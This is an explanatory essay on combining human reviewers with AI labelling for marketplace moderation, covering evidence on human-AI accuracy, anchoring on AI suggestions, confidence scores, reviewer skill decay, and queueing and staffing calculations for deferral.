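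A common proposal is to have the AI explain its label, so that people can spot bad reasoning. Four of the datasets include tests of this, using 16 forms of explanation, such as highlighting the words that influenced the AI. The tree was still more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. All three losses were on fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right 51% of the time, so the human judgments that settled the tree's disagreements were close to chance. For dermatologists, explanations added nothing to plain advice. Overall, explanations did not clearly improve people's discernment.

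### What the wider evidence finds

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving input from an AI. To compare results across different tasks and measures, the paper used Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results.

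| Comparison | Hedges' $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The result was slightly worse than average, at −0.27, for tasks that required choosing among set options, such as classification. Neither showing the AI's confidence nor adding an explanation made a significant difference.

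The split in the last two rows is the most useful finding for system designers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying bird photographs. People alone were right 55% of the time on the reviews, and the combination was right 69% of the time. On the photographs, people reached 81% and the combination 90%.

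Some of the same pattern could have a simpler explanation. People who mostly keep their own answers lose little by doing so when those answers are usually better than the AI's. If the two accuracies in the worked case are swapped, so that the person is right on 85% of listings and the AI on 80%, and the switching rates stay at 34% and 20%, the combination reaches 85.6% and beats both. The person is no better at judging when to switch than in the original case, where the combination fell short.

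That explanation is incomplete, though. If errors were independent, people looking at the birds must have accepted at least 65% of the correct advice they disagreed with, even if they never accepted a wrong suggestion. They could evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent. The hotel result can be explained without this ability, because people who switched in 78% of disagreements, regardless of who was right, would have reached 69%.

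Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis are old and not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI alone, with almost no overlap in studies. Across 420 papers, combinations of people and AI did better than people working alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18).

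The newer figure needs more caution than the older one. Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so for most of them we can't tell whether the person was adding anything. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20. AI agents also searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and people checked 30 papers at each stage. An auditing agent from a different developer found no wrong numbers in another 30 papers, but it agreed with only 83% of the decisions to include or exclude papers based on their full text.

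Results were better when people and AI did different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis found a difference in the same direction, but it included only three such experiments. In the newer data, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. Neither pattern shows cause and effect, since studies that divide the work or add explanations also differ in other ways. The average doesn't predict how any particular system will perform, because it combines speed, accuracy and creative quality, and results varied enormously between experiments.

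### Suggestions that didn't save time

One reason to show people an AI's label is to save them time. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this in a preregistered experiment. Several hundred crowd workers read quotes from community conversations and chose which themes applied. The main set had 200 quotes about health and vaccination in New York, with 20 possible labels and five workers per quote.

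Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw labels from GPT-4, either listed under the quote or already highlighted in the form. Some of the workers who saw the list also learned that the labels came from an AI. Another group saw suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B. A smaller test used quotes from Boston.

| Quotes | Suggestions | Average seconds per quote |
|---|---|---|
| New York | None | 54 |
| New York | GPT-4, listed | 78 |
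| New York | GPT-4, listed and identified as AI | 79 |
| New York | GPT-4, already highlighted | 66 |
| New York | Llama, listed | 91 |
| Boston | None | 72 |
| Boston | GPT-4, listed | 84 |

The suggestions didn't make anyone faster. Workers who saw them also had to rate how helpful they were, which probably accounts for some of the extra time, so the experiment doesn't show that suggestions slow people down. But the results make it unlikely that the rating step hid a large time saving, at least for tasks where the slow part is reading and interpreting the text. The workers had no particular reason to rush, and people paid by the item might behave differently.

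The suggestions had a much larger effect on the labels. A majority of the five workers chose about 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw them. The share that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI did little to deter them from choosing them.

Showing workers GPT-4's list changes what a researcher would conclude from the data. Unaided workers identified "basing decisions on data" as a reason for people's vaccine choices in 4 of the 200 quotes, making it one of the rarest reasons. Workers who saw the list identified it in 19, tying it for the second most common reason.

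Showing people the AI's label first also makes the AI look better than it is when their decisions are used to score it. Schroeder and colleagues scored each model with F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are in the reference set with the share of reference labels that the model found. GPT-4's output scored 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. A marketplace would also overestimate its AI if it measured it against the decisions of reviewers who had seen the AI's labels.

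These themes have no objectively correct answer, so the suggestions may have pointed workers to things they had missed. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident and failed the built-in comprehension checks no more often than those who didn't. But confidence and agreement would rise whether the suggestions were good or bad.

Schroeder's workers accepted most suggestions, while the people in Berger's datasets mostly resisted them. The tasks were very different, but one likely reason is that Schroeder's workers saw the suggestions before forming a view. In at least two of Berger's datasets, on deepfakes and rearrests, people had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's.

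### Confidence worth listening to

If people can't tell good advice from bad, the AI might help by reporting how sure it is. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) argue that the important property is metacognitive sensitivity, which is whether the AI is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. This differs from calibration, since an AI that is equally confident about every listing can be well calibrated but has no sensitivity. Developers can often fix poor calibration afterwards by rescaling the confidence scores, but rescaling doesn't change which labels get higher scores.

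Li and Steyvers work out how much this is worth to a person who uses the confidence scores as well as possible. Let $h$ be the person's accuracy, the same on every item, and $a$ the AI's. Let $d$ be the distance between the AI's average confidence when right and when wrong, measured in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. The person should follow the AI above some level of confidence and ignore it below. The combined accuracy is then

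$$h\big[a\,\Phi(t) + (1-a)\,\Phi(t+d)\big] + a\big[1-\Phi(t)\big], \qquad t = \frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{h(1-a)}{a(1-h)} - \frac{d}{2}$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. The part multiplied by $h$ covers items the person decides, and the rest covers correct labels accepted from the AI.

Suppose a reviewer who is 80% accurate can get advice from one of two AIs. The first AI is 85% accurate, but a correct label has higher confidence than a wrong one only 60% of the time. The second is 80% accurate, and a correct label has higher confidence than a wrong one 85% of the time. The reviewer reaches 85.4% accuracy with the first AI and 88.6% with the second. A marketplace that chose on accuracy alone would therefore buy the worse advisor, although the first AI would be the better choice if it were going to run unsupervised.

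Li and Steyvers tested the idea on 110 people, who watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which colour was most common. The AI's advice varied in accuracy and sensitivity, and people made better decisions when sensitivity was higher. The task is much simpler than reading a listing, and real reviewers may use confidence scores less sensibly than the formula assumes.

The remedy also requires an AI whose confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong, since otherwise the score can't help people choose. Li and Steyvers found that LLMs differ greatly in this respect, and that accuracy was an imperfect guide to which ones met the requirement. GPT-5-mini's confidence was almost useless on the deception questions that Xu and colleagues tried. Uninformative scores may be why showing confidence had no significant effect on average in the 2024 meta-analysis.

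### Answering before the advice arrives

The marketplace could ask reviewers for their own label before showing them the AI's. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses the standard version, in which a person answers, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. The first answer is independent of the AI's label, so the marketplace can use it to measure the reviewer's accuracy, estimate $r$ and $w$, or run the confirmation tree. But someone then has to do the whole job on every listing, so the AI saves no time.

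Even when people make their own estimate before seeing the AI's, their final answer isn't independent of it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an initial estimate and then saw an AI's. On average, their final estimates moved about halfway to the AI's, and the AI's influence was stronger under time pressure. Moving halfway is sensible if the AI and the expert are about equally good, but it can make the final estimate much worse when the AI is badly wrong.

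AI advice can also make reviewers less likely to say they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes experiments in which people could decline to answer. In one, with no money at stake, people declined 35% of the time without advice and 1% of the time with it. Putting money at stake raised the rate with advice only to 7%. The marketplace could use a reviewer's "I don't know" to send a difficult listing to a specialist, but it would lose most of those signals if it showed the AI's label first.

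Delaying the advice gives people time to think without requiring them to record an answer first. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) had people identify targets from a simulated drone. When the AI's advice was misleading, people were right 50% of the time with a fast AI and 61% with a slow one. The experiment can't show that the delay itself helped, because only 17 people took part and the slow AI was also more accurate overall, which may have changed how people treated its advice.

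If a recommendation is delayed, people may decide without waiting for it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested decision support for medical emergencies, with recommendations that appeared at the end of each case description. Participants answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared in 103 of 306 decisions where it was correct and 31 of 102 where it was incorrect. The delay therefore caused them to miss about a third of both the good and the bad advice.

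### Whether reviewers lose the skill they need

All these calculations treat the reviewer's ability as fixed, but it might decline if reviewers spend years approving an AI's labels and rarely work out an answer themselves. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

Suppose a reviewer with switching rates of 80% and 40% gradually stops recognising half of the AI errors they once caught. Listings that only the reviewer gets right fall from 11.3% to about 5.7%, and the other half become listings that both get wrong. Accuracy drops from 88.5% to 85.1%, so there is almost no reason to employ the reviewer.

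Several works from 2026 model how this could happen, using equations or computer simulations and not observations of real reviewers:

- In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026), simulated workers learn much less from a task done with AI than from one done alone, and heavy reliance can wear their skills down. Its hypothesis is that the damage stays hidden while the work is familiar and appears when the work changes.
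- *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) adds feedback. People hand over more work when the AI outperforms them, and the skills they stop using decay. Where they end up depends on how skilled and how reliant they were at the start, so two reviewers with the same AI can end up in different places.
- *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) considers an organisation that pays to maintain expertise. A better automatic checker can reduce what it is worth spending on people, which is fine until the checker stops working. Training can rebuild the expertise, but only after a delay.

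The first two assume skill loss, so they can show its consequences but not whether it occurs, or how fast. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) gives a more hopeful picture because it assumes that reviewing can improve both the specialist and the AI, and that nobody forgets anything. It models an organisation with three specialists, each checking a different AI, and enough time for one review per period. Choosing each review according to how everyone's skills had developed produced about 11% more completed work than assigning reviews at random. Simply reviewing the least accurate AI, and breaking ties in favour of the best specialist, achieved nearly all of that gain. Since the model leaves out forgetting, it can't show whether long use of AI would erode the specialists' skills.

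Evidence from real people is suggestive, but most of it comes from other kinds of work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research linking sustained AI use to lost skills, lower vigilance and weaker critical thinking. Heydari describes a field experiment in which students did better while they had an ordinary GPT-4 interface, but worse than a control group after they lost it. A tutoring version of the same model, with guidance from teachers, avoided most of the harm. This suggests how people use AI matters at least as much as whether they use it, though students learning a subject are in a different position from experienced reviewers.

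An organisation could easily miss the decline. In Heydari's example, assisted performance falls from 90 to 85 while unaided performance falls from 80 to 70, so the AI's apparent benefit grows from 10 points to 15 even though the system is doing worse. The marketplace can detect the decline by having reviewers label some listings without the AI and by hiding known violations in their ordinary work. If reviewers still do well alone but miss the planted violations, they have probably stopped checking carefully, and better incentives may help. If they do badly on both, they may need practice, which labelling listings without the AI would also provide.

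## How human speed limits the whole system

Every arrangement that uses people relies on a reviewer being free when a listing needs a label. Whether one is free depends on the arrival rate (the number of listings sent to reviewers each hour) and the review capacity (the number all the reviewers together can label in an hour). Utilisation, the share of time that reviewers are busy, is the arrival rate divided by the review capacity.

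When utilisation is above 100%, the backlog grows for as long as the overload lasts. Listings still have to wait when it is below 100%, because they arrive irregularly and some take longer to review than others. A reviewer with nothing to do at ten o'clock can't save that time for a rush at eleven. As utilisation rises, reviewers have less spare time to clear the backlog after each rush, so the next rush is more likely to arrive before they have finished.

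Suppose one reviewer needs two minutes per listing on average, and both the arrivals and the review times are random. The average wait before the review starts is then:

| Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 8 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 3 hours 18 minutes |

For several reviewers sharing one queue, *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, uses a standard formula to plan how many people should handle the cases that agents pass on:

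$$\text{average wait} = \frac{P_{\text{wait}}}{\text{capacity} - \text{arrivals}}$$

Here $P_{\text{wait}}$ is the probability that every reviewer is busy when a new item arrives. It can't exceed 1, so the average wait is at most 1/(capacity − arrivals). While every reviewer is busy, the queue shrinks on average by capacity minus arrivals per hour. When that difference is small, even a short queue takes a long time to clear.

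### Staffing the deferral queue

In the worked case, the system defers 200 listings an hour to six reviewers, who can each label 30 an hour. Together they can label 180, so the backlog grows by 20 listings an hour. By the end of an eight-hour shift, 160 listings are waiting, and the last one will wait about 53 minutes.

Seven reviewers can label 210 items an hour, which leaves a margin of 10. The average wait is therefore at most a tenth of an hour, or 6 minutes. With eight reviewers, the margin is 40 and the upper limit falls to 1.5 minutes. The full formula gives average waits of 5.2 minutes for seven reviewers and 0.8 minutes for eight, so the eighth reviewer cuts the wait by about 85%.

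Seven is enough only if the share of uncertain listings stays at 20%. That share could easily rise, for instance if sellers adopt wording the AI hasn't seen.

| Share sent to people | Average wait, seven reviewers | Average wait, eight reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1.2 minutes | 0.4 minutes |
| 19% | 2.2 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| 20% | 5.2 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| 20.5% | 11.2 minutes | 1.0 minute |
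| 21% | Keeps growing | 1.3 minutes |
| 22% | Keeps growing | 2.2 minutes |

With seven reviewers, the wait doubles if the share of cases passed to them rises by half a percentage point, and a rise of a full point overloads them. The marketplace could cause this by raising the confidence threshold slightly, even if the AI's accuracy stayed the same. *SARC* therefore treats the rule for passing cases to people and the number of people as a single decision.

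The calculation also assumes one shared queue. If the marketplace gave each of the seven reviewers a separate queue with a seventh of the listings, the average wait would be 40 minutes, because one reviewer could be idle while another had a backlog. Large platforms can't avoid some splitting. *QUEST* (2021), which describes Facebook's human review system, gives the example of a queue for possible hate speech from one particular market. Reviewers need to know the language, but each split makes the team less flexible.

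Real moderators often work faster than the marketplace's. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites a rate of 600 to 800 items a day, or roughly 75 to 100 an hour. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, report that Facebook had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023. Even if each reviewer checked 100 posts an hour for 160 hours a month, they would see only 0.4% of the posts.

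### Accuracy, labour and delay

The table compares the main arrangements at 1,000 listings an hour. The last column gives the smallest number of reviewers whose combined capacity exceeds the workload.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human labels per listing | Minimum reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 85% | 0 | 0 |
| One person per listing | 80% | 1 | 34 |
| Deferral | 87.6% | 0.2 | 7 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 90.3% | 1.28 | 43 |
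| AI advice | 83.0% to 88.5% | 1 | 34, if advice doesn't change the reviewers' speed |

The deferral row is the most optimistic of the five because it holds only if the AI's confidence perfectly separates easy listings from hard ones. These minimum teams also have little spare capacity. The deferral team would reach full capacity if listings rose by 5%, the team of 34 reviewers if they rose by 2%, and the tree's team of 43 if they rose by just over 1%.

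At $18 an hour, deferral costs $126 in wages for each hour of listings and prevents 26 of the AI's errors, or about $4.85 per error. Replacing deferral with the tree costs another $648 and prevents 27 more errors, at $24 each. If wages and errors are the only costs, the AI alone is cheapest when an error costs less than $4.85, deferral is cheapest between $4.85 and $24, and the tree is cheapest above $24. Advice is never the cheapest choice in this case, even at its best accuracy.

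The cost of delay can change how many reviewers are worth hiring. On average, about 17 deferred listings are waiting with seven reviewers, and fewer than three with eight. The eighth reviewer is worth the extra $18 an hour if keeping one listing waiting for an hour costs more than about $1.24. The delay may cost a seller of second-hand books much less than that, but it could cost far more if a dangerous product stays on sale until somebody reviews it.

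The harm from delay may also vary unpredictably from item to item. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) points out that on social media it depends on how many people view a post before a moderator reaches it. *SARC* covers actions that become hard to undo. If the average wait is longer than the time in which an action can be reversed, *SARC* suggests adding people, escalating fewer cases, or blocking the action by default.

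### When mistakes come back as work

Counting zero reviewers for AI alone understates the human work if errors cause complaints. Suppose each wrong label later takes up ten minutes of somebody's time. The AI's 150 errors then create 25 hours of human work for every hour of listings. Deferral creates about 27 hours, including 6.7 hours of reviews, so it needs only about 2 more hours than AI alone.

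Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, build this kind of rework into a mathematical model of a team that can do tasks by hand or review an AI's drafts. A draft takes a time $r$ to review. With probability $p$ an error escapes, and fixing it takes $\mu_R$ on average. Using the AI saves human time only if

$$r + p\,\mu_R < \tau_H$$

where $\tau_H$ is the average time for doing the task by hand. How quickly the AI produces the draft doesn't appear in the condition at all.

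If the team is already overloaded, the AI also has to take on enough of the work for the reviewers to keep up. Suppose the marketplace has 20 reviewers, and labelling every listing by hand would take 33.3 hours of their work each hour. If the AI route halves the human time per listing to one minute, including rework, the marketplace must send more than 80% of its listings that way to stop the queue from growing.

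Saving time on average can still lengthen the queue, because waiting depends on how much the task times vary as well as on their mean. For a single queue, Bartolucci and Vivo's formula is

$$\text{average wait} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \frac{1 + c^2}{2} \times \text{average task time}$$

where $\rho$ is utilisation and $c^2$ is the variance of the task times divided by the square of their mean. In their example, a manual task takes an hour with little variation ($c^2 = 0.10$). With the AI, most tasks take half an hour, but 15% come back as long repairs. The mean falls to 51 minutes while $c^2$ rises to 1.25.

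With one task arriving every two hours on average, the wait is 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with the AI. At nine tasks every ten hours, it is nearly five hours by hand and just over three with the AI. The AI shortens the wait only above about 0.76 tasks an hour, when the manual team is 76% busy, and lengthens it below that. These numbers illustrate the model and don't come from a real workplace. The model also leaves out manual errors that come back later, which favours doing the work by hand.

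### Deferral rules that respond to the queue

A fixed confidence threshold sends the same listings to people whether the queue is empty or hours long. Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that takes the queue into account. For each new post, their algorithm makes three decisions:

- **Classification:** whether the post stays up or comes down for now.
- **Admission:** whether to put it in the queue for human review.
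- **Scheduling:** which waiting post a reviewer should see next.

The algorithm sorts posts into types. Let $r_k$ be the expected harm per period from using the AI's label for a post of type $k$, let $\ell_k$ be how many periods the post will attract views, and let $Q_k$ be the number of posts of that type already waiting. The algorithm admits the post if

$$\beta\, r_k\, \ell_k \ge Q_k$$

The left side is the harm that a review could prevent, scaled by a constant $\beta$, and the right side stands for the delay that one more post would cause. To schedule reviews, the algorithm picks the type of post with the longest queue, after adjusting for how quickly people can review that type.

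If marketplace listings stay relevant for a day and a wrong label does one unit of harm per period, the algorithm with the recommended $\beta$ sends a hard listing to people when no more than 47 hard listings are waiting. It sends them an easy listing when no more than 8 easy ones are waiting. When the queue is long, it leaves more listings to the AI.

Lykouris and Weng prove that in the worst case, relying on the AI alone or sending every post to people makes the loss grow in proportion to how long posts stay relevant. Sending every post to people fails because the queue gets so long that nobody is viewing the posts by the time reviewers reach them. Under the new rule, the loss beyond that of an idealised planner with limited reviewers grows only with the square root of the time posts stay relevant. This guarantee holds even when arrivals and staffing change over time.

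In practice, the marketplace would have to learn $r_k$ from completed reviews. The AI gets no feedback on posts that reviewers never see, so it may never learn how to classify them. In one of Lykouris and Weng's examples, half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful. The text queue is always longer, so a simple learning rule never schedules a video for review. With no data on videos, it leaves all of them up. Their full algorithm prevents this by reserving a priority place in the review queue for one post at a time whose label would teach the AI something useful.

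Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, apply a similar idea to LLMs. The LLM answers each question several times, and the share of answers that agree serves as its confidence. Their algorithm, KL-PBD, then either accepts the most common answer or sends the question to an expert. It defers when

$$\text{accuracy at this confidence level} < 1 - \frac{\text{cost of deferring now}}{\text{cost of a wrong answer}}$$

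Deferring a question uses an expert's time and adds to the total waiting time, so the threshold chance of being right, below which deferring is worthwhile, falls as the queue grows. In the main simulations, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. If experts answered at once, it would be worth deferring any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. The simulated experts are slower, so the threshold is never above about 69%, even with an empty queue.

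KL-PBD uses the reviews that experts have finished to estimate how accurate the LLM is at each confidence level. Until it has enough reviews, it uses an estimate near the bottom of the plausible range, so it defers more often and collects more evidence. If it used the average accuracy so far, a few lucky answers at one level could make it stop deferring there, and it would get no more reviews to correct the estimate.

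Saketos and colleagues tested the method with small Qwen models on two sets of mathematics questions and one of medical questions. On the medical questions, the LLM's confidence was nearly useless. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger of the two main models was right only 79% of the time. An otherwise similar rule that took the LLM's confidence as accurate had 20 to 65 times the excess cost of the best version of KL-PBD. On the mathematics questions, where agreement was more informative, that rule worked about as well as the basic version of KL-PBD. The method's total excess cost is guaranteed to grow no faster than roughly the square root of the number of questions, so the excess per question shrinks as the system learns.

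Both guarantees assume that reviewers are always right. In the worked case, people are worse than the AI on easy listings, so Lykouris and Weng's rule would make the labels worse by sending easy listings to people whenever few listings were waiting for review. KL-PBD also assumes that the LLM's accuracy at each confidence level stays the same, so a change in sellers' wording could make what it has learned outdated. Both models also assume that reviewers are as careful with a hundred items waiting as with none.

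### What hurrying does to accuracy

A reviewer with a long queue can keep up by spending less time on each listing. In the drift-diffusion model, that means deciding on less evidence and making more mistakes. Bartolucci and Vivo don't assume that reviewers are tired or careless, but they also find that a reviewer who wants to minimise the total cost should check fewer drafts when the queue is long, because time spent on one draft delays all the others. In one of their examples, making risky drafts more common increases congestion enough to raise the threshold for checking a draft from an 11% chance of error to 33%.

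*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid on average. The lost time is a plausible cause, since the examiners' greater experience should have improved their work. If marketplace reviewers also become more lenient when hurried, most of the added errors will be prohibited listings that they approve.

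The evidence from radiology is mixed. In a small experiment, five radiologists read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at normal speed and then faster. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and 16 of 60 at the faster speed, and four of the five made more of them when reading faster. The increase is large, but its size is very uncertain because there were so few cases.

Records of ordinary work are harder to interpret. AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* reports that radiologists read an average of 46.6 exams on shifts with a diagnostic error and 34.1 on shifts without one. But shifts with more exams also give more chances to make a mistake. If half of all shifts had 30 exams, half had 60, and the error rate was always 1% per exam, shifts with an error would still average 49 exams and shifts without one 43. The comparison doesn't show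 whether the error rate per exam rose, or by how much.

AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a study that found no significant difference in reporting time between scans with discrepancies and control scans. CT scans with discrepancies took 25.8 minutes and controls took 25.0, while X-rays took 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. The samples were only 27 CT scans and 30 X-rays. Difficult scans also probably take longer and cause more errors, which could hide any harm from hurrying. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* covers a review by the radiologists Muroff and Berlin, who also found that many studies of the question used few radiologists and few scans.

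Time pressure can also change how people use AI advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people under time pressure decided faster when they saw the AI's advice first than under the other arrangements, but they also over-relied on it more. People without time pressure didn't show this pattern. A hurried team might therefore need fewer than the 34 reviewers in the advice row. If advice let each reviewer label 40 listings an hour, 26 would be enough, but if they reached that speed by copying the AI, the marketplace would pay 26 people and still get only the AI's 85% accuracy.

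A manager who watches only the length of the queue won't notice any of this, because hurried reviewing makes the queue shorter. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer, above which the system has to slow down, pause low-priority work or bring in more reviewers. It also recommends planting known errors in the queue and comparing what reviewers catch under their normal load with what they catch when they have enough time.

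The marketplace can also stay within such a limit by leaving some uncertain listings with the AI. Suppose the number of hard listings rises from 200 to 220 an hour and there are still seven reviewers. Leaving the extra 20 with the AI loses about 2.6 correct labels an hour, since the AI is right on 57% of them and a person on 70%. If the reviewers instead sped up to handle all 220, they would lose 2.2 correct labels an hour for each percentage point their accuracy fell. Hurrying is therefore worse if it lowers their accuracy by more than about 1.2 points.
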